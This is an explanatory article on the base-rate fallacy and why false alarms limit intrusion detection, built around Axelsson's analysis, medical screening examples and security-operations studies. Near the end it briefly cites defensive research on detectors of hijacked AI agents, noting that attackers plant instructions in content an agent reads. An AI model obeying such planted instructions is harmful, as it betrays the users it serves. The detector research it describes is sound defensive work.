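# The base-rate fallacy and the limit that false positives set on heuristic threat detection

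## How rare threats turn an accurate detector into a source of false alarms

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence in a single case while ignoring how common that thing is to begin with. Doctors make it when they treat a positive test for a rare disease as near-proof of the disease. It matters just as much when a machine searches mostly harmless material for something rare and dangerous, such as an intrusion in a network log, a virus among the files on a computer, or a request for help with a weapon among the questions people ask an AI model. Harmless items outnumber threats so heavily that even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than the threats produce real ones. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this older argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*,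 a paper he first presented in 1999.

### Four outcomes and four rates

A yes/no detector examines an item, which is either a threat or harmless, and either raises an alarm or stays silent. An alarm is a true positive if the item is a threat and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is harmless. Silence is a false negative, or miss, if the item is a threat and a true negative if it is harmless.

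The base rate, p, is the share of all examined items that are threats. The detection rate, d, is the share of threats that raise an alarm. Doctors call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, so a specificity of 98% means a false-alarm rate of 2%. Precision, q, is the share of alarms that are real threats. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate.

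Most of the trouble comes from confusing the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless items that trigger an alarm. Even when that rate is 1%, the share of alarms that are false, 1 − q, can be close to 100%.

A developer can measure d and f on any collection of known threats and known harmless items, whatever the proportion of threats. *Is “no test is better than a bad test”?*, a paper on mass testing for COVID-19, points out that sensitivity and specificity depend only on the test. Precision also depends on the population, so a developer can't calculate it from laboratory results without knowing the base rate where the detector will run.

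### A test that is right 99% of the time

Axelsson uses the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate: it is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a patient tests positive, how likely is it that the patient is ill?

Counting gives the answer most directly. Suppose a million people take the test.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
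|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Negative | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 people who test positive, 99 are ill, which is 0.98%, or about 1 in 100. The test wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people, but there are 9,999 healthy people for every sick one, so it produces about a hundred false positives per sick person. The flag rate, the share of all items that raise an alarm, is 1.01%, and almost all of those alarms are false.

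Accuracy is not a very useful measure here. A doctor who skipped the test and declared everyone healthy would be right about 99.99% of the population, making this approach more accurate than the test, but would find no one who was ill. The test is still useful because a positive result raises the chance of illness about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to nearly 1%, and a negative result lowers it to about one in a million.

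Bayes' theorem gives the same result without a population to count. It relates the probability of a cause given some evidence to the probability of the evidence given the cause. For a detector it reads:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are threats and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise one anyway. With the figures for the disease:

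(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.000099 / 0.010098 ≈ 0.0098

A third way of writing it uses odds, and it shows best where the difficulty lies. The odds of illness before the test are p/(1 − p), here 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is from a threat than from a harmless item. For an alarm that is d/f, here 0.99/0.01, or 99. Bayes' theorem then becomes a single multiplication:

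odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the starting odds by 99 gives 1/9,999 × 99 = 1/101, and odds of 1 to 101 are a probability of 1/102, again 0.98%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 99 is strong by most standards, but a threat is still unlikely because the odds started at about one to ten thousand.

The precision of a test therefore depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal screening test for chromosomal disorders, which affect about 1 in 1,000 fetuses when the mother is 20 and 1 in 38 when she is 42. The test's precision is 2% in the younger group and 34% in the older. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats a similar calculation that Germany's public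 health institute published for rapid COVID-19 tests. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, precision was 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 carried the virus and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 did.

### The highest false-alarm rate that a given precision allows

Anyone designing a detector has the reverse problem. The base rate is a fact about the world, someone has decided how many of the alarms ought to be real, and the designer needs to know how low the false-alarm rate must go. In odds form, precision q requires

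q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × d/f

and solving for f gives the ceiling:

f = d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

Any false-alarm rate above this value pushes precision below q. When threats are rare, p/(1 − p) is almost the same as p. For half of all alarms to be real, (1 − q)/q equals 1, so the false-alarm rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate. For nine in ten to be real, it can be no higher than roughly a ninth of the base rate. The table assumes a detection rate of 99%.

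| Base rate | Precision if the false-alarm rate is 1% | Highest false-alarm rate for 50% precision | Highest false-alarm rate for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0% | 1 in 1,010 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 90,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.099% | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 909,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099% | 1 in 1.01 million | 1 in 9.1 million |

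When the base rate drops tenfold, the false-alarm rate must also drop tenfold to keep precision the same. Raising the detection rate cannot make up the difference, because it cannot exceed 100%. In the disease example, a perfect detection rate would raise precision from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 9%. False alarms set the limit because a detector that already catches half of all threats can at most double its true alarms, while the number of false alarms can vary by factors of thousands.

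When the threat is rare, the detection rate is high and most alarms are false, precision is roughly the base rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) apply this approximation to an HIV test with a base rate of 0.2% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It gives a precision of 10%, compared with 9% from Bayes' theorem.

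The precision to aim for depends on how harmful a miss and a false alarm each are, so the formula alone can't determine it. If a positive screening leads to a cheap second test, a precision of 1% may be acceptable.

### Why the result surprises people

Axelsson admits that the answer to the disease problem surprised him too. Psychologists had worried about this error for decades. In 1955, Meehl and Rosen warned clinicians that using fallible tests to predict rare outcomes such as suicide would seriously mislead them. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, collects similar later warnings about companies giving lie-detector tests to entire workforces in which few people were guilty, and about detaining people judged likely to become violent.

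The best-known experiment is the taxicab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1972. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) discusses a version in which a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue, and a court test finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cabs, such a witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue, but also 17 of the 85 Green ones. The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, so it was more probably Green. People's median and most common answers are both 80%, which is just the reliability of the witness.

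Bar-Hillel gave the problem, with the colours reversed, to 52 people. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered the questions in their entrance exam, so they had reason to try. Of the 52, 36% answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%.

People make this error even though they can use a base rate. When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out of the story, almost everyone gave the correct 15%. When they kept the witness but applied the 85/15 split to cab accidents instead of cabs, with fleets of about equal size, the median answer fell to 60%. They argued that a difference in accident rates suggests a cause (reckless Green drivers), while a difference in fleet size does not. Bar-Hillel got a similar shift by replacing the witness with weaker evidence. The victim did not see the cab but heard an intercom, a device found in 80% of the cabs of the rarer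 colour and 20% of the others, and the median answer was 48%. She concluded that people ignore base rates because they seem irrelevant beside evidence about the particular case. If she is right, people are especially likely to ignore the base rate when they judge an alarm, because the alarm points to one specific file or user and the general rarity of attacks seems irrelevant to it.

Experts also commit the base-rate fallacy. In 1978 Casscells and two colleagues asked 20 house officers, 20 fourth-year students and 20 attending physicians at Harvard Medical School how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease, if the disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and nothing is known about the person's symptoms. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones. Of the 60 respondents,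 11 gave that answer. Almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

Cosmides and Tooby (1996) note that 2% is correct only if the test catches every case, which the question leaves out, and only if the patient is drawn at random from the population. Doctors mostly test people who already seem unwell, so a higher answer is not absurd. But 95% would require the patient to have had about an even chance of having the disease before the test, and the question rules out any such knowledge. Results were little better in a 2014 repeat, in which 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students answered 2%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

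The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people get base-rate problems wrong largely because of how experimenters state them. He and Hoffrage reason that people meet the world as a series of cases and can handle counts of cases far better than probabilities. They call such counts natural frequencies. Stated this way, a breast cancer screening problem would say that 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is then 8 out of 103, and readers don't have to consider the base rate separately because the counts already include it.

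To test this, they gave 15 problems, including the taxicab problem, to 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. With probabilities, 16% of answers were Bayesian when the problem gave all three rates and 28% when it gave a simpler pair of figures. With natural frequencies, the shares were 46% and 50%. A companion study found that percentages of people, unlike raw counts, brought no improvement. Physicians also do better with frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians reached the right answer in 46% of cases with frequencies, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites a figure of 10% with conditional probabilities from their work.

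Later studies also find that natural frequencies help, but by less. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who failed with natural frequencies had converted the counts back into probabilities, as school had taught them to. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight diagnostic problems in percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of them answered incorrectly, often with confidence, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students.

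Gigerenzer seems right that the format matters, and anyone reporting a detector's performance would do well to give counts. But understanding the results better does not reduce the number of false alarms. A doctor who understands Bayes' theorem perfectly still has to follow up 10,098 positive results to find the 99 patients who have the disease.

### Signatures and heuristics

A detector's lowest achievable false-alarm rate depends a good deal on how it recognises threats. A signature is a pattern that identifies a known threat, such as a stretch of code copied from a captured virus. Few harmless items contain that pattern by chance, so false alarms are usually rare. But as Beznosov (2012) notes in *Intrusion Detection*, detection by known patterns finds only known attacks, and someone has to discover and analyse each new threat before a signature for it can exist. A heuristic is a rule or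 score that flags items resembling threats, such as programs that hide their own code or try to alter other programs. It can catch a virus that no one has seen before, but it can also flag a harmless program, which may hide its code to deter copying or alter other programs to update them. Loosening the rule to cover more new threats also flags more of these harmless programs.

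## Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system searches computer and network activity logs for signs of a break-in. Some systems use signatures, while others use anomaly detection, a heuristic method that learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. Axelsson used a hypothetical but plausible site to calculate how low the false-alarm rate would have to be for a person to be able to work with the alarms.

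### A small site with two intrusions a day

Axelsson's calculation assumes a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers running Unix and a couple of dozen users. With detailed logging, the site writes about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson guessed that there would be one or two attempted intrusions a day and used the higher figure. His earlier study of attacks on SunOS, a version of Unix, suggested that an average intrusion leaves traces in about 10 records, so he grouped the records into events of 10. The base rate is therefore 2 intrusions in the day's 100,000 events. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

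A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives this officer one false alarm a day. A perfect detector adds two true alarms, so two in three alarms are real (Axelsson writes 66%). A detector that catches 70% of intrusions adds 1.4 true alarms a day on average, for a precision of 1.4/2.4, or 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be respectable for most classifiers, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision falls to about 2%.

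| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision, 100% detection | Precision, 70% detection | Precision, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

As with the disease test, raising the detection rate improves precision very little. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, doubling the detection rate from 50% to 100% raises precision from 1% to 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, with the detection rate still at 50%, raises precision to 9%.

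When the detector raises no alarm, however, it is nearly always correct. With 70% detection, it misses 0.6 intrusions a day among almost 100,000 events that raise no alarm, so an event without an alarm has about a 6 in a million chance of being an intrusion. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The site still misses an intrusion about every other day.

The required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which readers often remember as the paper's result, depends on a guessed base rate and on choosing that about half the alarms should be real. With 70% detection, these assumptions give a maximum false-alarm rate of 1.4 in 100,000.

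Axelsson uses "false-alarm rate" in two senses, which makes the paper harder to follow. He defines it as the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, but when he writes that an officer can handle few alarms if the rate is "50% or so", he means the share of alarms that are false. Under his definition, a rate of 50% would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. The confusion has persisted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from published work and found that some authors used the share of alarms that are false, others the share of attacks missed, and others an average of two different rates. One survey he examined compared detectors using figures that their developers had calculated with different formulas.

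### How real detectors compared

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, doubted that even detectors built on fixed rules could catch half or more of the intrusions with a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000. He judged these detectors more favorably in the 2000 journal version. By then he had plotted published test results against his requirement of 70% detection at that false-alarm rate, using the best figure wherever a study gave a range.

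The largest test was run by Lincoln Laboratory for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its staff simulated a network with traffic like that of an Air Force base and a research institute, inserted attacks, and invited developers to try their signature-based detectors on it. The best detector came close to the requirement, but two others had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher.

Warrender and colleagues (1999) studied system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, recorded from nine Unix programs, mostly on machines in everyday use. One of their results came very close to the requirement, and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, also did well. Helman and Liepins (1993) tested two anomaly detectors, and both missed the requirement by a factor of ten or more. Across the studies, the weaker systems had false-alarm rates between ten and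 a thousand times too high, and some still failed to catch 70% of attacks. Axelsson estimated that their precision at his imagined site would be between 0.15% and 15%.

Axelsson had little trust in the good results. US export restrictions kept the DARPA data from him, so he couldn't check whether the simulated traffic resembled real traffic. The detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false alarms did not increase. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. The developers had also practised on data very similar to the test data. A designer can always get few false alarms by writing a narrow signature, but an attacker can then evade it by slightly varying the attack.

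Axelsson has less evidence against anomaly detection than about signatures. He relies on the two tools in Helman and Liepins, the only report of its kind he could find. Warrender's team had also trained detectors on normal behaviour to pick out departures from it, and those were among the best performers. The comparison therefore shows little more than that some anomaly detectors of the 1990s were far from usable at a site like the one he considered. His statement that such methods "may have a long way to go" is about right.

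### What counts as an intrusion

Axelsson called his base rate subjective and asked for measurements. These are rare because the organisations that have the data seldom share it. The most useful are in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They worked with the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a nine-member team that watches the organisation's systems and deals with alarms, known as alerts. They analysed 115.6 million alerts from its network monitor between 2018 and 2022, along with investigators' reports on the 11 successful attacks known from those years.

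The centre had eleven successful attacks in four years, far fewer than Axelsson's two a day, but his figure was for attempted intrusions, and the centre had vastly more of those. In the last 578 days of the data, attempts that an automatic blocker stopped produced 3.9 million alerts, nearly 7,000 a day. Most were address scans, in which someone tries one address after another to see which ones respond, and officers don't need to be told about each scan.

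The monitor's measured precision also depends on the definition. Of the 14.4 million alerts in those 578 days, 0.01% came from successful attacks and 27% from failed attempts. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for that activity. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24%. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as threats and at least 27% if attempts do too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, cites the 0.01% as a sign that Axelsson's constraint still holds. Strictly, that figure is the monitor's precision, which becomes the base rate for the analyst or program that sorts the alerts.

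Axelsson's model leaves out how a detector's false-alarm rate depends on what harmless activity looks like at a particular site, so a rate measured in a laboratory may not hold elsewhere. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, one of whom put the share of false alarms at 99%. Most of the false alarms turned out to be benign triggers, in which harmless activity matches a detection rule. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to slip into websites, so every sale set off an alarm, and the centre could not turn off the signature.

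Axelsson also treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect, which he admitted was a simplification. The Illinois monitor led to the discovery of 7 of the 11 attacks, or 64%, close to the 70% he had assumed. But in all four missed attacks, the attacker had taken over an existing user's account and then did things that barely stood out on the network, such as stealing some credentials or sending a few phishing emails. Users and other parties reported those attacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that misses are as worrying as false alarms. This counts against Axelsson's claim that the false-alarm rate is *the* limiting factor, because even a monitor with no false alarms would have missed the same four attacks.

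### The unit of analysis

A false-alarm rate means little unless the unit being counted is known. Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing his unit at 10 audit records. If he had used single records, the base rate would have stayed the same, at 20 intrusive records in 1,000,000, but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have meant ten false alarms a day instead of one.

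Larger units have a greater effect and can seem to remove the problem. Suppose the detector gives one verdict per user per day. With 24 users and two intrusions a day, each through a different account, the base rate is 1 in 12. A false-alarm rate of 1% then produces one false alarm every four or five days. At a detection rate of 70%, precision is 86%.

Most of the difficulty remains when the detector judges a user's whole day instead of single events. Each user generates more than 4,000 events a day, and a detector that flags the user whenever any one event looks suspicious has that many chances to be wrong. To keep its false-alarm rate per user at 1%, it needs a rate per event of about 1 in 400,000, which is stricter than Axelsson's (assuming errors on different events are independent). A larger unit helps only if the detector combines the evidence within it, so that several weak signs count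 for more than one. Judging a whole day at once also means the officer may have to wait until evening to learn of the intrusion.

In *Finding Harmony in the Noise*, Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined the weak signals in many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives. Given that count, the company seems to have defined attacks much more broadly than the Illinois centre did, so the two results can't be compared directly. But the result does show that many poor alerts can together contain enough information for a precise detector.

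Counting false alarms in very small units makes the problem look hopeless. Erbacher took a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small chunks in which networks send data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a rate he considers typical or even optimistic, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst handles about 12 an hour, so each shift would need some 37,000 analysts. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that analysts handle every flagged packet separately. One misjudged download can consist of thousands of packets, which an analyst would dismiss together. Erbacher concedes that the problem is smaller for whole sessions. He also objects, fairly, that researchers often say analysts can skip obvious false alarms without ever testing whether they can.

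Real alert counts have the same ambiguity. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues traced to successful attacks in their last 578 days, 1,101 came from a single break-in. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password, and used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords for more than three hours. The other 13 alerts came from two attacks, 12 from one and 1 from the other. The analysts needed to notice only one of the 1,101 alerts, but all of them arrived after the attacker got in.

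### Whether people stop trusting the alarms

Axelsson's requirement depends on the officer as much as on the detector. He believed that if precision was low, the officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to check them all. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most people would not tolerate even half the alarms being false. He noted that nobody had done such an experiment in computer security.

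In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had participants play junior analysts and decide which alarms to pass to a senior colleague. They recruited the participants at a university in North Carolina. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The analysis covers 51 people.

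The group with more false alarms did not miss significantly more attacks. Its median participant forwarded 86% of the true alarms, against 83% in the other group. However, participants with more false alarms took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. Of the alarms they forwarded, a median of 33% were true, compared with 80% in the other group.

The base rate explains most of that last result, which Layman and Roden read as a loss of accuracy. The medians for the 50/50 group imply that its members passed on about a fifth of the false alarms. Someone just as skilled who faced 7 true and 43 false alarms would pass on about 6 true ones and 9 false ones, for a precision of around 40%. The other group's median precision was 33% and its average 42%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly. The experiment therefore gives little sign that false alarms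 made people worse at the task. It was also unlikely to reveal a loss of trust, because it lasted under an hour and participants never learned whether their decisions had been right. Layman and Roden cite an earlier phishing study in which detection did suffer when 99% of the signals were harmless.

Working analysts complain about false alarms but keep checking them. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The analyst who gave the figure of 99% added that "we still have to look at them". Some who worked for outside customers reported too much to them, for fear of looking incompetent or being fined. But Axelsson's scenario did occur at the retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool detected the malware that was stealing customers' card data, and the company's team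 in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis did nothing.

Researchers also disagree about how much false alarms matter to analysts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 study of practitioners, reviews research in which burnout is attributed to false positives, workload and poor support from managers. It notes one exception, a study by Kokulu and colleagues, who found that practitioners did not see false positives as a main problem and complained more about managers who cared for metrics above usability. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, because an analyst who regards an alert as correct but unimportant may not call it a false positive.

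An analyst's working hours set a firmer limit on false alarms than the analyst's trust in the alerts does. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation gets roughly 100 alerts a day. At the centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain after filtering, and an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each. Even 200 alerts at 10 minutes each would take 33 hours of work a day. At 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, Axelsson's lone officer could not keep up with the 100 false alarms a day produced by a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce ten a day, which would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. Only about one alarm in eight would be real, and whether that is acceptable depends entirely on whether the officer keeps checking. Axelsson's stricter figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore depends on his psychological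 assumption.

Many centres suppress alarms before anyone sees them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which designers hope will widen coverage, add significantly to analysts' workload. It also describes a centre that used better design principles to reduce the load without losing coverage. Engineers can instead write exceptions for known false alarms, but according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) these accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Some products close alerts automatically. A phishing tool that *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested with 167 analysts resolves every email it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest.

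Language models can now do this sorting for many kinds of alert, but they can also dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gave a model each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the user's role and normal hours. The model closed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from 32.7 a day to around 3. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an actual attack, and the whole system's detection rate fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. Axelsson feared that weary officers would ignore alarms, and a program that wrongly dismisses alarms without the officer's knowledge has the same effect.

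### Later arguments about the limit

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in fields such as product recommendation but was hardly used in working intrusion detection, despite years of research on anomaly detection. One reason they gave was that errors do more harm in intrusion detection, where each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, than in book recommendation, where a bad suggestion harms nobody. They added that normal network traffic varies enormously, that good test data is scarce, and that someone must still work out whether an anomaly is an attack. This extends Axelsson's argument by explaining where the false alarms come from. Unusual but harmless behaviour is common on a real network, and an anomaly detector will flag it.

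Erbacher thinks the field has mostly forgotten Axelsson's warning. He reports that detectors without signatures had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100 at the time of his review, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. By his account, this was at most a tenfold improvement in almost twenty years, and data volumes grew faster over the same period. He presents Axelsson's argument as one about detection without signatures, though Axelsson also applied it to signatures. He proposes that researchers study their false positives as closely as their true positives, to learn which kinds of false alarm a later step could remove.

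A more fundamental challenge comes from information theory. Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, ask which of two products a company should buy if one detects 10% more attacks and the other raises 10% fewer false alarms. Their answer is a single score that takes the base rate into account, which Gu (2006), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing IDSs*, writes as

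capability = I(X; Y) / H(X)

X is whether an event is an intrusion, and Y is whether the detector raises an alarm. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about X before consulting the detector, and the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the detector's output removes. The ratio I(X; Y)/H(X) is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

On Axelsson's figures, better detection surprisingly raises the score more than fewer false alarms do. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 scores 0.60. Raising its detection rate to 100% increases the score to 0.92, while removing all its false alarms increases it only to 0.67. A detector that catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.58, almost as much as the first, although 98% of its alarms are false.

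The two approaches use different measures of a detector's value. An alarm with a precision of 2% is very informative, because it narrows the search from 100,000 events to about a hundred, whereas a missed intrusion stays hidden among all the events that raised no alarm. But the score doesn't account for the officer's time, and a hundred events a day may be more than the officer can check. Axelsson's claim that false alarms are the limiting factor therefore applies to detectors whose alarms go to a person with little time. If a second program could check the hundred events quickly and accurately, his argument would be much weaker.

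Axelsson argued that, in the circumstances he described, a detector's performance depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises intrusions. He held that developers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, because even a tiny false-alarm rate per harmless event can produce false alarms that far outnumber the real ones. He left open how often intrusions occur, what unit of analysis suits each kind of attack, what precision a security officer would tolerate, and whether detectors could catch new attacks or impostors without anomaly detection. He also wrote that proving detectors could not meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

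## Setting the threshold when a miss and a false alarm cost different amounts

Most detectors give each item a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. Axelsson wanted a setting that caught 70% of intrusions with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. The right setting for another site depends on how well its detector separates threats from harmless items and on how much each kind of mistake costs.

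### Overlapping scores and the ROC curve

Threats usually score higher than harmless items, but some harmless items look suspicious and some threats look ordinary, so the scores overlap. Signal detection theory represents the two sets of scores as overlapping curves, often bell-shaped. The distance between their centres, written d′, measures how well the detector tells threats from harmless items. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires a detector with a larger d′.

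*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment in which participants looked for faulty products with the help of one of two automatic alarm systems, one with a d′ of 2.6 and the other with a d′ of 1.05. Half of the products were faulty, and at that base rate 90% of the better system's alarms were correct, compared with 70% of the weaker system's.

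The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Axelsson notes that every detector's curve runs from 0% on both rates, when it flags nothing, to 100% on both, when it flags everything. He gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also raises a false alarm on Rudolph the reindeer.

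The straight line between the curve's end points represents guessing. Flagging half of all items at random flags half of the threats and half of the harmless items, so a useful detector's curve must lie above that line. The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of an item that scores exactly at the threshold. A good curve is steep on the left, where a few more false alarms add many detections, and nearly flat on the right.

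### Why only the left edge matters when threats are rare

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the better of the two alarm systems has an area of 0.97, which most researchers would call excellent. The table shows how this system would perform if threats were rare.

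| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.90% | 0.009% |
| 1% | 61% | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 24% | 0.31% |
| 0.01% | 13% | 57% | 1.3% |
| 0.001% | 4.8% | 83% | 4.6% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real. That range takes up one hundred-thousandth of the width of the ROC plot, so it has almost no effect on the area under the curve.

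Two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve can therefore perform very differently at the low false-alarm rates that matter. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers that both had an area of 0.8. Based on the score distributions they used, one would catch 32% of the positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the other would catch 4%.

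The ROC curve stays the same when the base rate changes, because each of its axes is a rate within a single class. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the area under the curve is 0.934 whether positives make up 50% or 5% of the cases, while precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

Published tests often contain a far higher share of attacks than a working detector would meet. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the audited test sets that also contained normal cases. One detector they tested had an area under the curve of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks,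 its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

That precision also depended on which harmless sessions were counted. It was 11.7% with only ordinary sessions and 3.9% with only those the benchmark classes as hard.

### Precision-recall curves and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, so it shows how the rarity of threats affects precision. Guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate, however many items the detector flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared programs that search for a type of gene, using a test set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the largest area under its ROC curve, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program had a smaller ROC area, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. They also reviewed 33 published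 studies with unequal classes, of which 22 used ROC curves and 4 used precision-recall curves.

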